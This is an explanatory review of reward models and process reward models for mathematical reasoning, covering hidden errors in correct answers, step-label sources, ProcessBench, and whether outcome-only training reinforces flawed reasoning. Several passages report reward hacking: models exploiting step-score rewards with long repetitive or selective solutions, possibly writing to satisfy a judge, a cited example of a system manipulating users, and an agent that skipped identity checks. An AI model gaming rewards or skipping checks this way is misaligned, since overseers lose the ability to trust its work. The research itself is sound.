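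In one experiment, a language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked the one it scored highest. The researchers then removed the question from the reward model's input or replaced it with one from another problem. The table shows how often the chosen solution was correct, averaged over four sets of problems.

| Solver and reward model | Single solution | Picked with the question | Picked without it | Picked with a wrong question |
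|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Skywork 7B, best of 16 | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Llama 8B scoring whole solutions, best of 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Llama 8B scoring steps, best of 8 | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Removing the question lowered the score by less than half a point with the Qwen solver and by 2 to 3 points with the much weaker Llama solver. Even with Llama, the reward models kept over 70% of their advantage over a single solution. They can apparently get most of this advantage by favoring solutions that look coherent and complete.

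The reward models use the question when they have it. A wrong question did more damage than a missing one, and with the Llama solver it eliminated the benefit of choosing among eight solutions. Changing the numbers in a question shifted the scores much more than deleting the question. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models check whether the question and solution are consistent, without understanding how one leads to the other.

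Another explanation for the small effect of removing the question is that solutions usually repeat the important numbers, so a reward model can infer much of the problem from the solution. This works as long as the solver has read the problem correctly. If the problem asks for the area of a circle with a diameter of 6 and the solver takes 6 as the radius, the solution is coherent but gives 36π, and only the question shows that the answer should be 9π.

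## Models that score reasoning step by step

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, so in principle it can detect a wrong step in a solution that reaches the right answer. Whether it does so in practice depends largely on where its training labels came from.

### From step scores to a solution score

For each step in a solution, a process reward model reads the problem and the solution up to that step, then estimates the probability that the step is correct. Unlike a generative reward model, it usually outputs only numbers.

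One of the problems that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, show to their labelers asks for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. With x as the numerator, x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 6x − 14 and x = 14. Suppose a model forgets to double the 7, writes 5x = 6x − 7 and concludes that x = 7. A process reward model might score its four steps like this:

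| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| Call the numerator x | 0.95 |
| x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.90 |
| 5x = 6x − 7 | 0.30 |
| x = 7 | 0.90 |

To compare whole solutions, developers combine the step scores, usually by multiplying them or taking the lowest. Here the product is 0.23 and the minimum is 0.30. The product estimates the probability that every step is correct, but it penalizes longer solutions. Twenty steps at 0.97 have a product of 0.54, slightly below the 0.56 of a three-step solution with scores of 0.97, 0.97 and 0.60. The minimum scores the longer solution far higher, at 0.97 compared with 0.60. Lightman and colleagues tried both methods and got their best results with the product.

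The same scores can locate the first error. If rⱼ is the score for step j, then, in the formula that Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) use in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*,

P(first error at step j) = r₁ × r₂ × … × rⱼ₋₁ × (1 − rⱼ)

This gives a 60% chance that the first error is at step 3 and a 23% chance that there is no error.

The last step shows why labels usually stop at the first error. "x = 7" follows correctly from the line before it but is false, so labelers could reasonably disagree about whether to mark it right or wrong. Stopping there also saves work, since one wrong step is enough to show the solution is flawed. But a model trained on such labels gets little training on what happens after a mistake, including any corrections.

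### Human labels for 800,000 steps

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, were the first to collect human step labels on a large scale. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels for steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. Labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous steps, such as valid but unhelpful ones. The researchers mostly chose convincing solutions with wrong answers, because their current model had mistakenly rated these highly. Only 14% of the labeled solutions end in a correct answer.

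"Let's Verify Step by Step" compared a process model, which scores each step of a solution, with an outcome model, which learned only to predict whether the final answer was right. A language model wrote 100 solutions to each of 234 questions from recent exams, and each reward model selected the solution it scored highest. The process model's selection had the right answer 72.9% of the time, and the outcome model's 63.8%. The most common answer among the 100 solutions was right 61.3% of the time.

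The two models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. They used their large process model instead of human labelers to grade solutions for training smaller models. Step labels worked best. Labels for whole solutions worked better when they came from the large process model than from checking the final answer. The researchers attribute this difference to solutions that reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning.

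### Labels from continuations

Human step labels are expensive, so many developers generate labels automatically. In a widely used method called Math-Shepherd, a language model continues a partial solution several times from the step in question, and a program checks the final answers. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used eight continuations per step and two kinds of label:

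soft label = number of continuations with the right answer / 8

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation has the right answer, otherwise 0

Suppose a solution to x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 contains the false line 5x = 6x − 7. A continuation that solves this line gets 7. A continuation that also checks the result finds that 7/(21 − 7) is 1/2 instead of 2/5, redoes the multiplication and gets the correct answer, 14. If six of eight continuations recover like this, the soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1, although the line is false. A correct step in a very hard problem might lead to the right answer in only one of eight continuations, which gives it a soft label of 0.125.

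This method brings the blindness of outcome scoring back into the step labels. A false step gets a good label whenever the continuations reach the right answer, whether they correct the error, ignore it or make a second error that cancels it. Suppose each continuation from a false step has a chance g of ending in the right answer. The soft label is then g on average, and the hard label marks the step correct with probability

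1 − (1 − g)⁸

With eight continuations per step, the hard label marks 86% of false steps as correct if g is 22%, the figure for whole solutions in Yeadon and colleagues' physics study. If g is 10%, it marks 57% of false steps as correct, rising to 97% with 32 continuations.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless got their best results by accepting a step if any continuation succeeded. Requiring more successes made the trained models worse, probably because it rejected too many sound steps in hard problems.

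Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels from seven language models with human labels on part of PRM800K. The model labels matched the human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps. The researchers then had a model judge read the successful continuations and discount any that had explicitly corrected the step being labeled. With the better of their two judges, agreement rose to between 67% and 71%. This method still counts a continuation in favor of a false step when two errors cancel out.

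### ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can find the first wrong step in a solution. It has 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models. Annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics marked the first error in each solution or found none. The researchers kept a solution only if three annotators, out of at most five, agreed on the verdict, and discarded the rest, about 30%.

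Half of the solutions in each dataset have the right final answer, so the annotations also give a hidden-error share:

| Dataset | Right answers | With an error | Hidden-error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH, competition problems | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH, olympiad level | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The share rises with difficulty, as it did when Rao and colleagues re-marked answers that had passed an automatic check. Zheng and colleagues count missing justifications as errors, so their standard is closer to Guo and colleagues' than to the physics study's. Their annotators agreed less often on flawed solutions. Among the Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators agreed on 80% of the sound ones but only 48% of the flawed ones. The discarded solutions were therefore probably flawed more often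 than the rest, which would make the reported shares of flawed solutions too low. The solutions come from models of 2024 or earlier, so these shares are weak evidence about current models.

ProcessBench requires a model to identify the first wrong step in a flawed solution and to report no error in a sound one. The score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on the two groups, so a model can't do well by approving everything. One model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels correctly judged 95% of the sound solutions to Omni-MATH problems but only 4% of the flawed ones, for a score of 7.7.

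Zhang and colleagues, from the same Qwen team at Alibaba, looked separately at the 521 flawed solutions with right answers. Their paper averages the four datasets equally, which gives the seven GSM8K solutions as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH. Pooling them gives these results:

| Process model | First errors found, of 521 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on Math-Shepherd's labels | 19 (4%) |
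| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 174 (33%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 290 (56%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 342 (66%) |

The first two models started from the same language model, so the large gap between them comes from their training data. The team released the last two models itself, and trained them only on solutions where the continuation labels and a model judge agreed on where the first error was. In an earlier trial, this filter removed about 60% of the data.

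A language model that writes out its analysis can do even better. Across all of ProcessBench, o1-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024, scored 87.9, while the larger Qwen process model scored 78.3.

### Why best-of-N is an outcome test

Before ProcessBench, researchers usually tested process models as Lightman and colleagues had, by using them to pick the best of N solutions to each problem and counting how often the chosen solution had the right final answer. This test checks only the final answer, so a process model gets full credit for picking a solution that reaches the right answer through a false step.

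A model can even do worse on this test because it judges steps well. Suppose there are four solutions to a problem, all with a false step but two with the right answer. A perfect process model would give all four low scores, so its pick might be right only half the time. A model that scored solutions only by whether the final answer was correct would pick a right answer every time.

Zhang and colleagues found that the two tests ranked three kinds of training labels in opposite orders. All three models started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

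| Source of step labels | Training samples | Right answers, best of 8 | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The best-of-8 scores differ by only a point, and all three are below the 66.2% from taking the most common answer. The differences on ProcessBench are much larger. The human labels' advantage may not come only from better labeling, because they cover different solutions from the other two sets. The continuation and judge labels cover the same solutions, so this problem doesn't affect the comparison between them.

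Continuation labels also work less well on harder problems. On GSM8K, they gave the best score of the three kinds of labels, 74.0 compared with 68.2 for human labels. On Omni-MATH, they gave 19.8, compared with 44.3 for human labels. The model trained on them found only 12% of the first errors in flawed Omni-MATH solutions and wrongly flagged 46% of the sound solutions. On hard problems, continuation labels can miss errors and mark sound steps as wrong, because a false step can still lead to the right answer and a sound one often doesn't.

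Zhang and colleagues also found that four of the open process models they tested gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so these models were partly acting as outcome models.

Continuation labels also change how the scores should be combined. If each score estimates the chance of eventually getting the right answer, multiplying them counts the same risk repeatedly. If five steps each score 0.75, the product is 0.24, although the estimated chance of success is still 75%. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last step's score worked better for models trained on continuations, while the product or minimum worked better for models trained on labels from people or a judge.

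### Plausible false steps that get high scores

Even Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which did well on ProcessBench, approves many wrong steps. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues tested it on PRMBench, a benchmark of step-by-step solutions with planted errors. It approved 69.3% of the wrong steps and rejected about 4% of the correct ones. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, a language model altered the PRMBench solutions and people checked the results.

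Agrawal and colleagues attribute part of the problem to imbalanced training data. In PRM800K, 73% of the steps are correct even though few of the solutions are, because a wrong solution often has several correct steps before its first mistake. A model trained to label steps one at a time can therefore do fairly well by favoring the "correct" label.

The proposed remedy, PRISM, trains the model to score a correct next step above an incorrect one after the same partial solution. It lowered the share of wrong steps the model approved from 69.3% to 47.1% but raised the share of sound steps the model rejected to 12.7%. Some of the steps labeled incorrect in PRISM's training data are true statements from later in the same solution, and are incorrect only because they come too early. The model may therefore have learned partly to reject steps that skip ahead.

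In a comparison by Agrawal and colleagues, GenPRM-7B, a process model that writes an analysis before its verdict, rejected 74% of wrong steps but also 48% of sound ones. Rejecting sound steps is the opposite of over-crediting, which they describe as common to different kinds of process model.

They also show why approving false reasoning limits best-of-N. Suppose a fraction s of solutions is sound, and a reward model approves all of these and a fraction α of the unsound ones. If it picks at random among the solutions it approves, then as N grows, the chance that its pick is sound approaches

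s / (s + (1 − s)α)

This equals 1 − H from the earlier formula for the hidden-error share, with α in place of g. If 40% of solutions are sound and the model approves half of the unsound ones, its pick is sound at most 57% of the time, however many solutions it can choose from. Wrongly rejecting sound solutions only means that the model needs more solutions to choose from. The result applies to a model that only approves or rejects whole solutions, so PRMBench's per-step rate of 69.3% can't be used for α.

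### The case for scoring likely success

A soft label of 0.75 for a false step is wrong if the label is supposed to measure whether the step is valid. But it may be the right label for a search program that extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the most promising. The program does better to keep the false line 5x = 6x − 7, from which six of eight attempts recover, than a correct line from which only one in eight succeeds. Researchers often call a model that estimates this chance of success a value model, but as Gadetsky and colleagues note, some papers use "process reward model" both for value models and for models that judge whether a step is valid.

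Gan, Zhou and colleagues compared several kinds of training labels in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026). For each kind, the table gives the ProcessBench score and the shares of right answers on a set of 500 MATH problems with best-of-N and with beam search. The best-of-N share is averaged over six solvers and five values of N. In beam search, the reward model repeatedly chose which four partial solutions to keep.

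| Training labels | ProcessBench score | Best-of-N | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human step labels | 56.6 | 69.1% | 59.8% |
| Final answers only | 37.6 | 73.9% | 75.2% |
| Human labels and the model's own confident guesses | 2.1 | 66.1% | 64.4% |
| Human labels and final answers, new method | 65.8 | 74.4% | 78.6% |

The model trained only on final answers was much worse at finding errors than the one trained on human labels, but better at choosing solutions and far better at guiding a search. When the model trained on human labels guided the search, the solver scored below the 65.8% it got from single attempts in the best-of-N test.

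This comparison probably understates how well human labels work in best-of-N. Gan and colleagues ranked solutions by the last step's score, a method Zhang and colleagues had found to work poorly for models trained on human labels. The human-labeled model was also trained on only a fifth of PRM800K. Neither point changes the beam search result much, since beam search has to score each partial solution as it stands, but more labels might have helped there too.

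The model that scored 2.1 in the third row had human labels for some solutions. For the others, it used its own predictions as labels whenever it was at least 90% confident, so its score isn't evidence about continuation labels. A score that low means it was almost always wrong on either the sound solutions or the flawed ones, so it probably gave nearly the same verdict on all of them.

The new method estimates, at each step, the chance that sound reasoning goes wrong and the chance that flawed reasoning recovers, so it can learn from a final answer without assuming that every earlier step was sound. When Gan and colleagues trained this model on final answers alone, its score fell by only 0.2 points in best-of-N but by 9.6 on ProcessBench. Its ProcessBench score of 56.2 was still close to the 58.3 it got from human labels alone, so a model can learn a good deal from final answers about where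 errors are.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, also trained process models on final answers without using continuations. Their method assumes that a solution with a wrong answer has at least one wrong step and that one with a right answer has none. A model trained this way scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for the same base model trained on the same solutions with Math-Shepherd's labels. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their models lag behind those trained on human step labels, and that the second assumption fails when a right answer comes from flawed reasoning. That assumption fails for about half of the right answers to Omni-MATH problems in ProcessBench.

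## What training on final results does to the reasoning

Reinforcement learning that checks only final answers rewards lucky successes as much as sound ones, so it could make flawed reasoning more common among correct answers. It could also make flawed reasoning less common among them, because sound reasoning succeeds more often and so earns more reward.

### Which route training reinforces

Suppose a model can either derive the answer to a problem, which gets it right 90% of the time, or guess from a pattern, which gets it right 40% of the time. At first the model uses each method in half of its attempts, so it is right 65% of the time, and 31% of its right answers come from guessing.

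GRPO, a common training method, has the model attempt the same problem several times, then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average here is 0.65. A lucky guess scores 0.35 above that, so training reinforces it. But 60% of guesses fail, and each failure scores 0.65 below the average. On average, guesses score 0.25 below the group's average and derivations 0.25 above it, so training makes derivations more common. Once the model uses a derivation in 90% of attempts, the hidden-error share is under 5%.

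On a harder problem, the model's attempts at a derivation may never reach the answer. If guessing still gives the right answer 40% of the time, the average score is 0.2, and guesses score 0.2 above that on average. Every right answer then comes from a guess, so training makes guessing more common. If the model has to use the same approach on every problem, guessing scores higher overall when fewer than 44% of the problems are of the easier kind.

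Training can also make the guesses better. If s is again the chance of sound reasoning and g the chance that unsound reasoning gives the right result, the model is right with probability s + (1 − s)g. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *Beyond Correctness* to show that rewards can rise without better reasoning. Raising s by one percentage point adds 1 − g points to the reward, and raising g by one point adds 1 − s. With s = 0.6 and g = 0.25, a one-point increase in s raises the reward almost twice as much as a one-point increase in g (0.75 points against 0.4). With s = 0.2 and g = 0.1, it raises the reward only slightly more (0.9 against 0.8).

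### A comparison from 2022

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of these two kinds of feedback on a language task. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One version of their model learned to imitate solutions written by people, which they count as process feedback. A second version wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those with the right final answer, and repeated the cycle. In a third version, an outcome reward model chose which solutions to train on. Human raters then checked 200 solutions with right answers from each version for wrong steps.

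| Trained on | How the model picked one of 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
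| Choices of an outcome reward model | outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The first two versions gave nearly the same number of wrong answers, but the one trained on final answers made more hidden errors. The raters often disagreed, so its hidden error rate of 19.8% could range from 7.9%, if both raters had to find an error, to 31.7%, if one was enough. The other version's rate of 11.4% could range from 4.8% to 18.0%. The version trained on final answers did worse under either rule. In one solution, it worked out that a man uses 6 face masks a day, then wrote "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by 2, which gave the right number for two days.

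The last row is surprising because that outcome reward model was trained only on final answers. Yet its judgments of individual steps matched human step labels 85% of the time, and matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a bad step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

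These results don't show that training on final answers made the reasoning worse, because the raters didn't check the model before that training. The closest before-and-after comparison is the version that first imitated human solutions and then trained on final answers. Its wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, and its hidden-error share rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, a difference well within the noise.

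### Evidence that outcome rewards improve reasoning

The strongest case comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, in which Wen, Liu and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@K. They prove a general form of the 90%-and-40% calculation. Their main assumption, the "Logic Prior", is that sound reasoning is more likely than unsound reasoning to produce the right answer. With b for the chance that sound reasoning scores right, the average advantage in GRPO is proportional to

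(1 − s)(b − g) for sound reasoning, and −s(b − g) for unsound reasoning

so whenever b is greater than g, training makes sound reasoning more likely.

Here g is an average over all unsound reasoning, so training still reinforces a particular false method that always works on the training problems. For example, it would reinforce cancelling a shared digit if the training problems were only the four fractions where that works. The proof also covers only the training problems, and Wen and colleagues say it guarantees nothing about new ones.

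Their experiments compare Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, with a version that other researchers had trained on the final answers to 17,000 mathematics problems. Given enough attempts at each problem, the original model catches up on Pass@K, which had led some researchers to conclude that this kind of training adds no new ability. But AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. In one AIME problem about a rhombus, the original model assumed that the rhombus was a square and still reached the correct answer, 480. On CoT-Pass@K, which should exclude such cases, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The difference was smaller on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

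The judge was a model with 8 billion parameters that read each solution three times. Repeated readings help it catch errors it sometimes misses, but not errors it always misses. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their results could also mean the trained model learned to write solutions in which this judge finds no fault. They checked some of the judge's rejections by hand and agreed with them, but that doesn't show that the solutions it approved were sound.

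Another of their experiments relies less on the judge. They trained fresh copies of the base model on solutions from different stages of the reinforcement learning. Solutions from later stages produced models that reached the correct final answer more often, even when the judge had found errors in those solutions. This shows that later solutions are more useful for training, but not that they are free of errors.

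Flawed solutions also survived training. After 400 steps, nearly all attempts at most of the training questions reached the right answer, but on the median question the judge accepted the reasoning in only about 70% of the right answers. Training on final answers can't do much about the other 30%, because GRPO reinforces attempts that score above their group's average, and when every attempt in a group is right, they all score the same.

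### What final results can teach in principle

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from results need not require vastly more data than learning from scores for each step. They start with attempts that have only a total score, find the step scores whose sums best fit those totals, and pass them to any algorithm that learns from step scores. This adds an error of at most the order of

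T^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / N)

where T is the number of steps, N the number of attempts, |R| the number of candidate scoring rules and δ the chance that the bound fails. C is smaller when the data cover the steps that the trained model might take. Keeping the bound constant when the number of steps doubles takes eight times as many attempts. That can be expensive, but it is far milder than the exponential growth that earlier analyses allowed for.

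The proof requires that the data cover the relevant steps, that the true scoring rule be among the candidates, and that the total equal the sum of the step scores. Hidden errors break the last condition if the step scores are meant to measure validity. Suppose each valid step in a four-step solution is worth a quarter of a point. A solution with one invalid step should total 0.75, but an answer check gives it 1 if the answer is right. The condition holds if only the right answer earns points, but then the theorem is about learning to get right answers, whether or not the steps are valid.

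*The Critical Horizon* (2026), another theoretical paper, states this limit explicitly. A learner that sees only results can detect a wrong step only if the step changes how often the result is right. The line about two days in a day doesn't change the product, so the learner couldn't detect the error from any number of final answers.

### Evidence that flawed routes survive

In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) studied models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia, often several times. For each question, they grew a tree of partial attempts and paired better next steps with worse ones to train the model to prefer the better ones. In an outcome-only version, they ranked steps only by the final answers those steps led to, while the full version also used a process reward model's score for each step. With outcome-only selection, 19.8% of the preferred examples were flawed but led to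 correct answers, compared with 10.7% when step scores were included.

The researchers then tested both versions and three earlier systems on 1,500 questions. The last column follows from the other two.

| System | Right answers | With a flawed step before the answer | Right answers without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO-Step | 474 | 26.8% | 347 |
| PRO-Step, outcome-only version | 447 | 40.3% | 267 |
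| ReasonRAG | 430 | 21.6% | 337 |
| StepSearch | 457 | 33.0% | 306 |
| Search-R1 | 439 | 33.3% | 293 |

Step scores gave the model more right answers and a smaller hidden-error share. The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because both versions used the same trees and training settings. The other rows show that the hidden-error share depends on more than the kind of reward. Search-R1 also learned from final answers alone, but its share is 7 points lower than the outcome-only version's. ReasonRAG has the lowest share of all, even though, according to Kim and colleagues, it scores its steps by the final answers they lead to. Its difference from PRO-Step could be due to chance.

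The rates are high partly because the judge, an open model called QwQ-32B, had instructions to mark a step as flawed unless it made a verifiable contribution, so even a redundant search counts as flawed. QwQ-32B also labeled the training data for PRO-Step's process reward model, which gives PRO-Step an advantage. When Claude Opus 4.7 relabeled about 500 steps, it agreed with QwQ-32B on 91% of final-answer steps, 77% of searches and 56% of reasoning steps. The hidden-error figures exclude final-answer steps, where the two models agreed most.

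Mathematics models can also retain flawed reasoning during training. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on final answers and used a larger model to judge its reasoning along the way. Accuracy rose steadily, but the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed at around 30%.

If accuracy rises while the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stays constant, the model still reasons soundly more often. Suppose right answers rise from 40% to 80% of attempts, and 30% of them are always flawed. Sound solutions then rise from 28% to 56% of attempts, and flawed successes from 12% to 24%. If sound reasoning always gives the right answer, g, the share of flawed attempts that still reach the right answer, rises from 17% to 55%. The model would have become better at reasoning, and either it would also have become much better at reaching the answer without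 sound reasoning, or its remaining flaws would have become less damaging.

Training can also leave a model with reasoning that has little to do with its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut its reasoning short at successive points and measured how much the probability of its answer changed. They also tested whether another model could work from the reasoning alone, without seeing the question. After training, the answer depended less on the reasoning in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the reasoning was less sufficient on its own in 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

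On tasks where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. Wen and colleagues' assumption fails in this case. If the answer doesn't depend on the written reasoning, b and g are about equal, and rewarding right answers doesn't favor sound reasoning. Yu and colleagues added rewards for both measures, which improved them without reducing accuracy.

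### Filtering by process and outcome together

Models learn to exploit step scores when researchers add them to the reward to fix this problem. When Ye and colleagues blended the average step score into the reward, their model wrote long, repetitive solutions. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks was 47.3%, compared with 49.9% when only final answers were rewarded. Ding and colleagues rewarded the proportion of correct steps before the first error, and their model learned to write only high-confidence steps and skip the rest.

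Ye and colleagues' alternative, PROF, uses step scores from a process reward model only to choose the training data. The model generates more attempts than training will use, and a program sorts them into right and wrong. PROF keeps the right attempts with the highest average step scores, along with either the lowest-scoring wrong attempts or a random selection of them. The reward still depends only on the final answer, so the model gains less from writing steps that merely score well.

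The filter misses many flawed solutions. In a sample of 2,000 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training, a Claude model found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the right answers. Discarding the half with the lowest step scores removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, compared with 50% for a random half. About 18% of the remaining right answers still had flawed reasoning. Even so, average accuracy rose from 49.9% to 51.7%. With a small Llama model, filtering both right and wrong answers lowered accuracy slightly, from 23.6% to 22.7%, while filtering only the right answers raised it to 25.4%.

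Ding and colleagues keep flawed successes in the data but give them less credit. A right answer with sound reasoning earns 1, a right answer with flawed reasoning earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1. When most attempts at a problem fail, the group's average is below 0, so training still encourages flawed successes. Once most attempts are right and sound, the average is above 0, and training discourages flawed successes. This scoring lowered the share of flawed successes and raised accuracy, which fits the paper's finding that they help early in training and hold the model back later.

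*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) trains models on their own solutions, keeping only those that have the right answer and pass every check on their reasoning. In the first round, the reasoning checks excluded about 34% of the solutions with right answers. After five rounds of training on GSM8K, accuracy on the harder MATH-500 had risen from 45.5% to 51.2%. When solutions were filtered only for right answers, accuracy peaked at 47.2% in the second round and then fell to 46.2%.

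Process rewards can also change which errors remain. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, rewarding reasoning that met a rubric cut Miracle Steps from 175 to 50, but a milder kind of fault rose from 67 to 118. The researchers attribute the rise to more detailed solutions, which leave more room for minor flaws.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Some compare a model before and after training on final answers, while others compare that training with a method that also checks the reasoning. The table gives the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning.

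| Study | Judge | Before | After training on final answers | With process feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | people | not measured | 19.8% | 11.4% |
| Uesato and colleagues, after imitating human solutions | people | 11.4% | 12.1% | not applicable |
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | about 30% | about 30% | lower |
| Ye and colleagues | Claude | 26% | 8% | 6% |
| Kim and colleagues | QwQ-32B | not measured | 40.3% | 26.8% |

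Process feedback gave the lower share each time, although the difference between 8% and 6% is small. The before-and-after results vary much more, so training on final answers could improve reasoning and still improve it less than process feedback would.

Ding and colleagues found a hidden-error rate of about 30% after training, while Ye and colleagues found about 8%, although both started from the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They used different judges and different training problems. Ding and colleagues tracked the model on its training problems, while Ye and colleagues examined its right answers to test problems. Those test problems included MATH-500, which was fairly easy for the model (it was right about 82% of the time), and easy problems tend to produce fewer hidden errors. The drop from 26% to 8% that Ye and colleagues reported may also be partly an artifact, since the two figures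 come from separate audits of different sets of solutions.

Training on final answers discourages a flaw only to the extent that the flaw leads to wrong answers, so its effect on reasoning depends on the task. A false line in a calculation often leads to a wrong answer, but a redundant search or an unsupported guess about a well-known fact often doesn't, which probably contributes to the 40.3% in question answering. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues wrote that they expected rewarding outcomes to improve the process more in mathematics than elsewhere. Their contrasting example was a system that manipulates its users, because manipulation can raise the satisfaction those users report.

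## How far the measured rates can be trusted

A gated score requires an output to pass every check, so it falls as testers add checks, even when the quality of the work stays the same. If an output has a 98% chance of passing each check and the checks are independent, it has an 89% chance of passing 6 checks and a 67% chance of passing 20. Vo and colleagues, whose audit of business agents gave the highest rate of flawed successes, applied at least 73 checks to the route the agents took. Under the same assumptions, an agent would have a 23% chance of passing all 73.

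The effect is weaker when failures occur together. If 2% of outputs fail each of 20 checks, 98% pass all 20 when the same outputs fail every time, but only 60% do when no output fails more than one check.

*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) provides data on how much failures overlap. The benchmark tests models on 150 engineering problem templates, each in 15 versions with different numbers. Requiring a model to solve all 15 versions is equivalent to requiring it to pass 15 checks. The third column shows how often a model with a given average score would solve all 15 if failures were independent.

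| Model | Average score | All 15 solved, if independent | All 15 solved, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 83% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 82% | 87% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 97.2% | 65% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9% | 62% | 72% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 4% | 31% |

GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini have almost the same average, but they are 13 points apart on the gate because GLM's failures are concentrated in fewer templates. The gate therefore adds information about reliability, but it also means a score based on 6 checks can't be compared with one based on 73.

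A single check can also flag more responses if it applies many times in each one. EngTrace includes a program that recomputes the calculations shown in a response. The program flagged at least one calculation as wrong in 23.2% of right answers from Qwen3-235B and 14.3% of those from Claude Sonnet 5. But it could read about 10 calculations in each Qwen response and about 5 in each Claude response. If errors are independent, the rate per calculation is about 2.6% for Qwen and 2.9% for Claude, so Qwen's higher rate per answer is mainly due to showing more calculations.

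False alarms add up across checks. If an output must pass 20 independent checks, and each wrongly fails 2% of flawless outputs, about a third of flawless outputs will be rejected.

### Partial credit, severity weights and rubrics

With partial credit, the score doesn't fall just because there are more checks. If each check passes 98% of the time, the average score is 98% whether there are 6 checks or 20. But partial credit can hide a serious failure among many trivial passes. Suppose a tester applies 20 checks to a booking agent, one on whether the customer confirmed the payment and 19 on the form of its messages. Run A fails only the confirmation check and scores 95%, while run B fails three checks on form and scores 85%.

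| Scoring method | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0% | 0% |
| Equal partial credit | 95% | 85% |
| Severity weights, with confirmation worth 10 | 66% | 90% |
| Equal credit, capped at 50% without confirmation | 50% | 85% |

The gate gives the runs the same result, and giving every check equal credit ranks the worse run first. Average process scores in *Willful Disobedience* similarly favored the one model that sometimes skipped identity checks. Severity weights correct the order here only if confirmation counts for more than three checks on form combined, and someone has to decide whether it should.

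A rubric can set such limits in advance, like the olympiad marking scheme that caps a proof at 5 points when its last part is flawed. But experts have to write a rubric for each task, while a gate needs only a list of checks.

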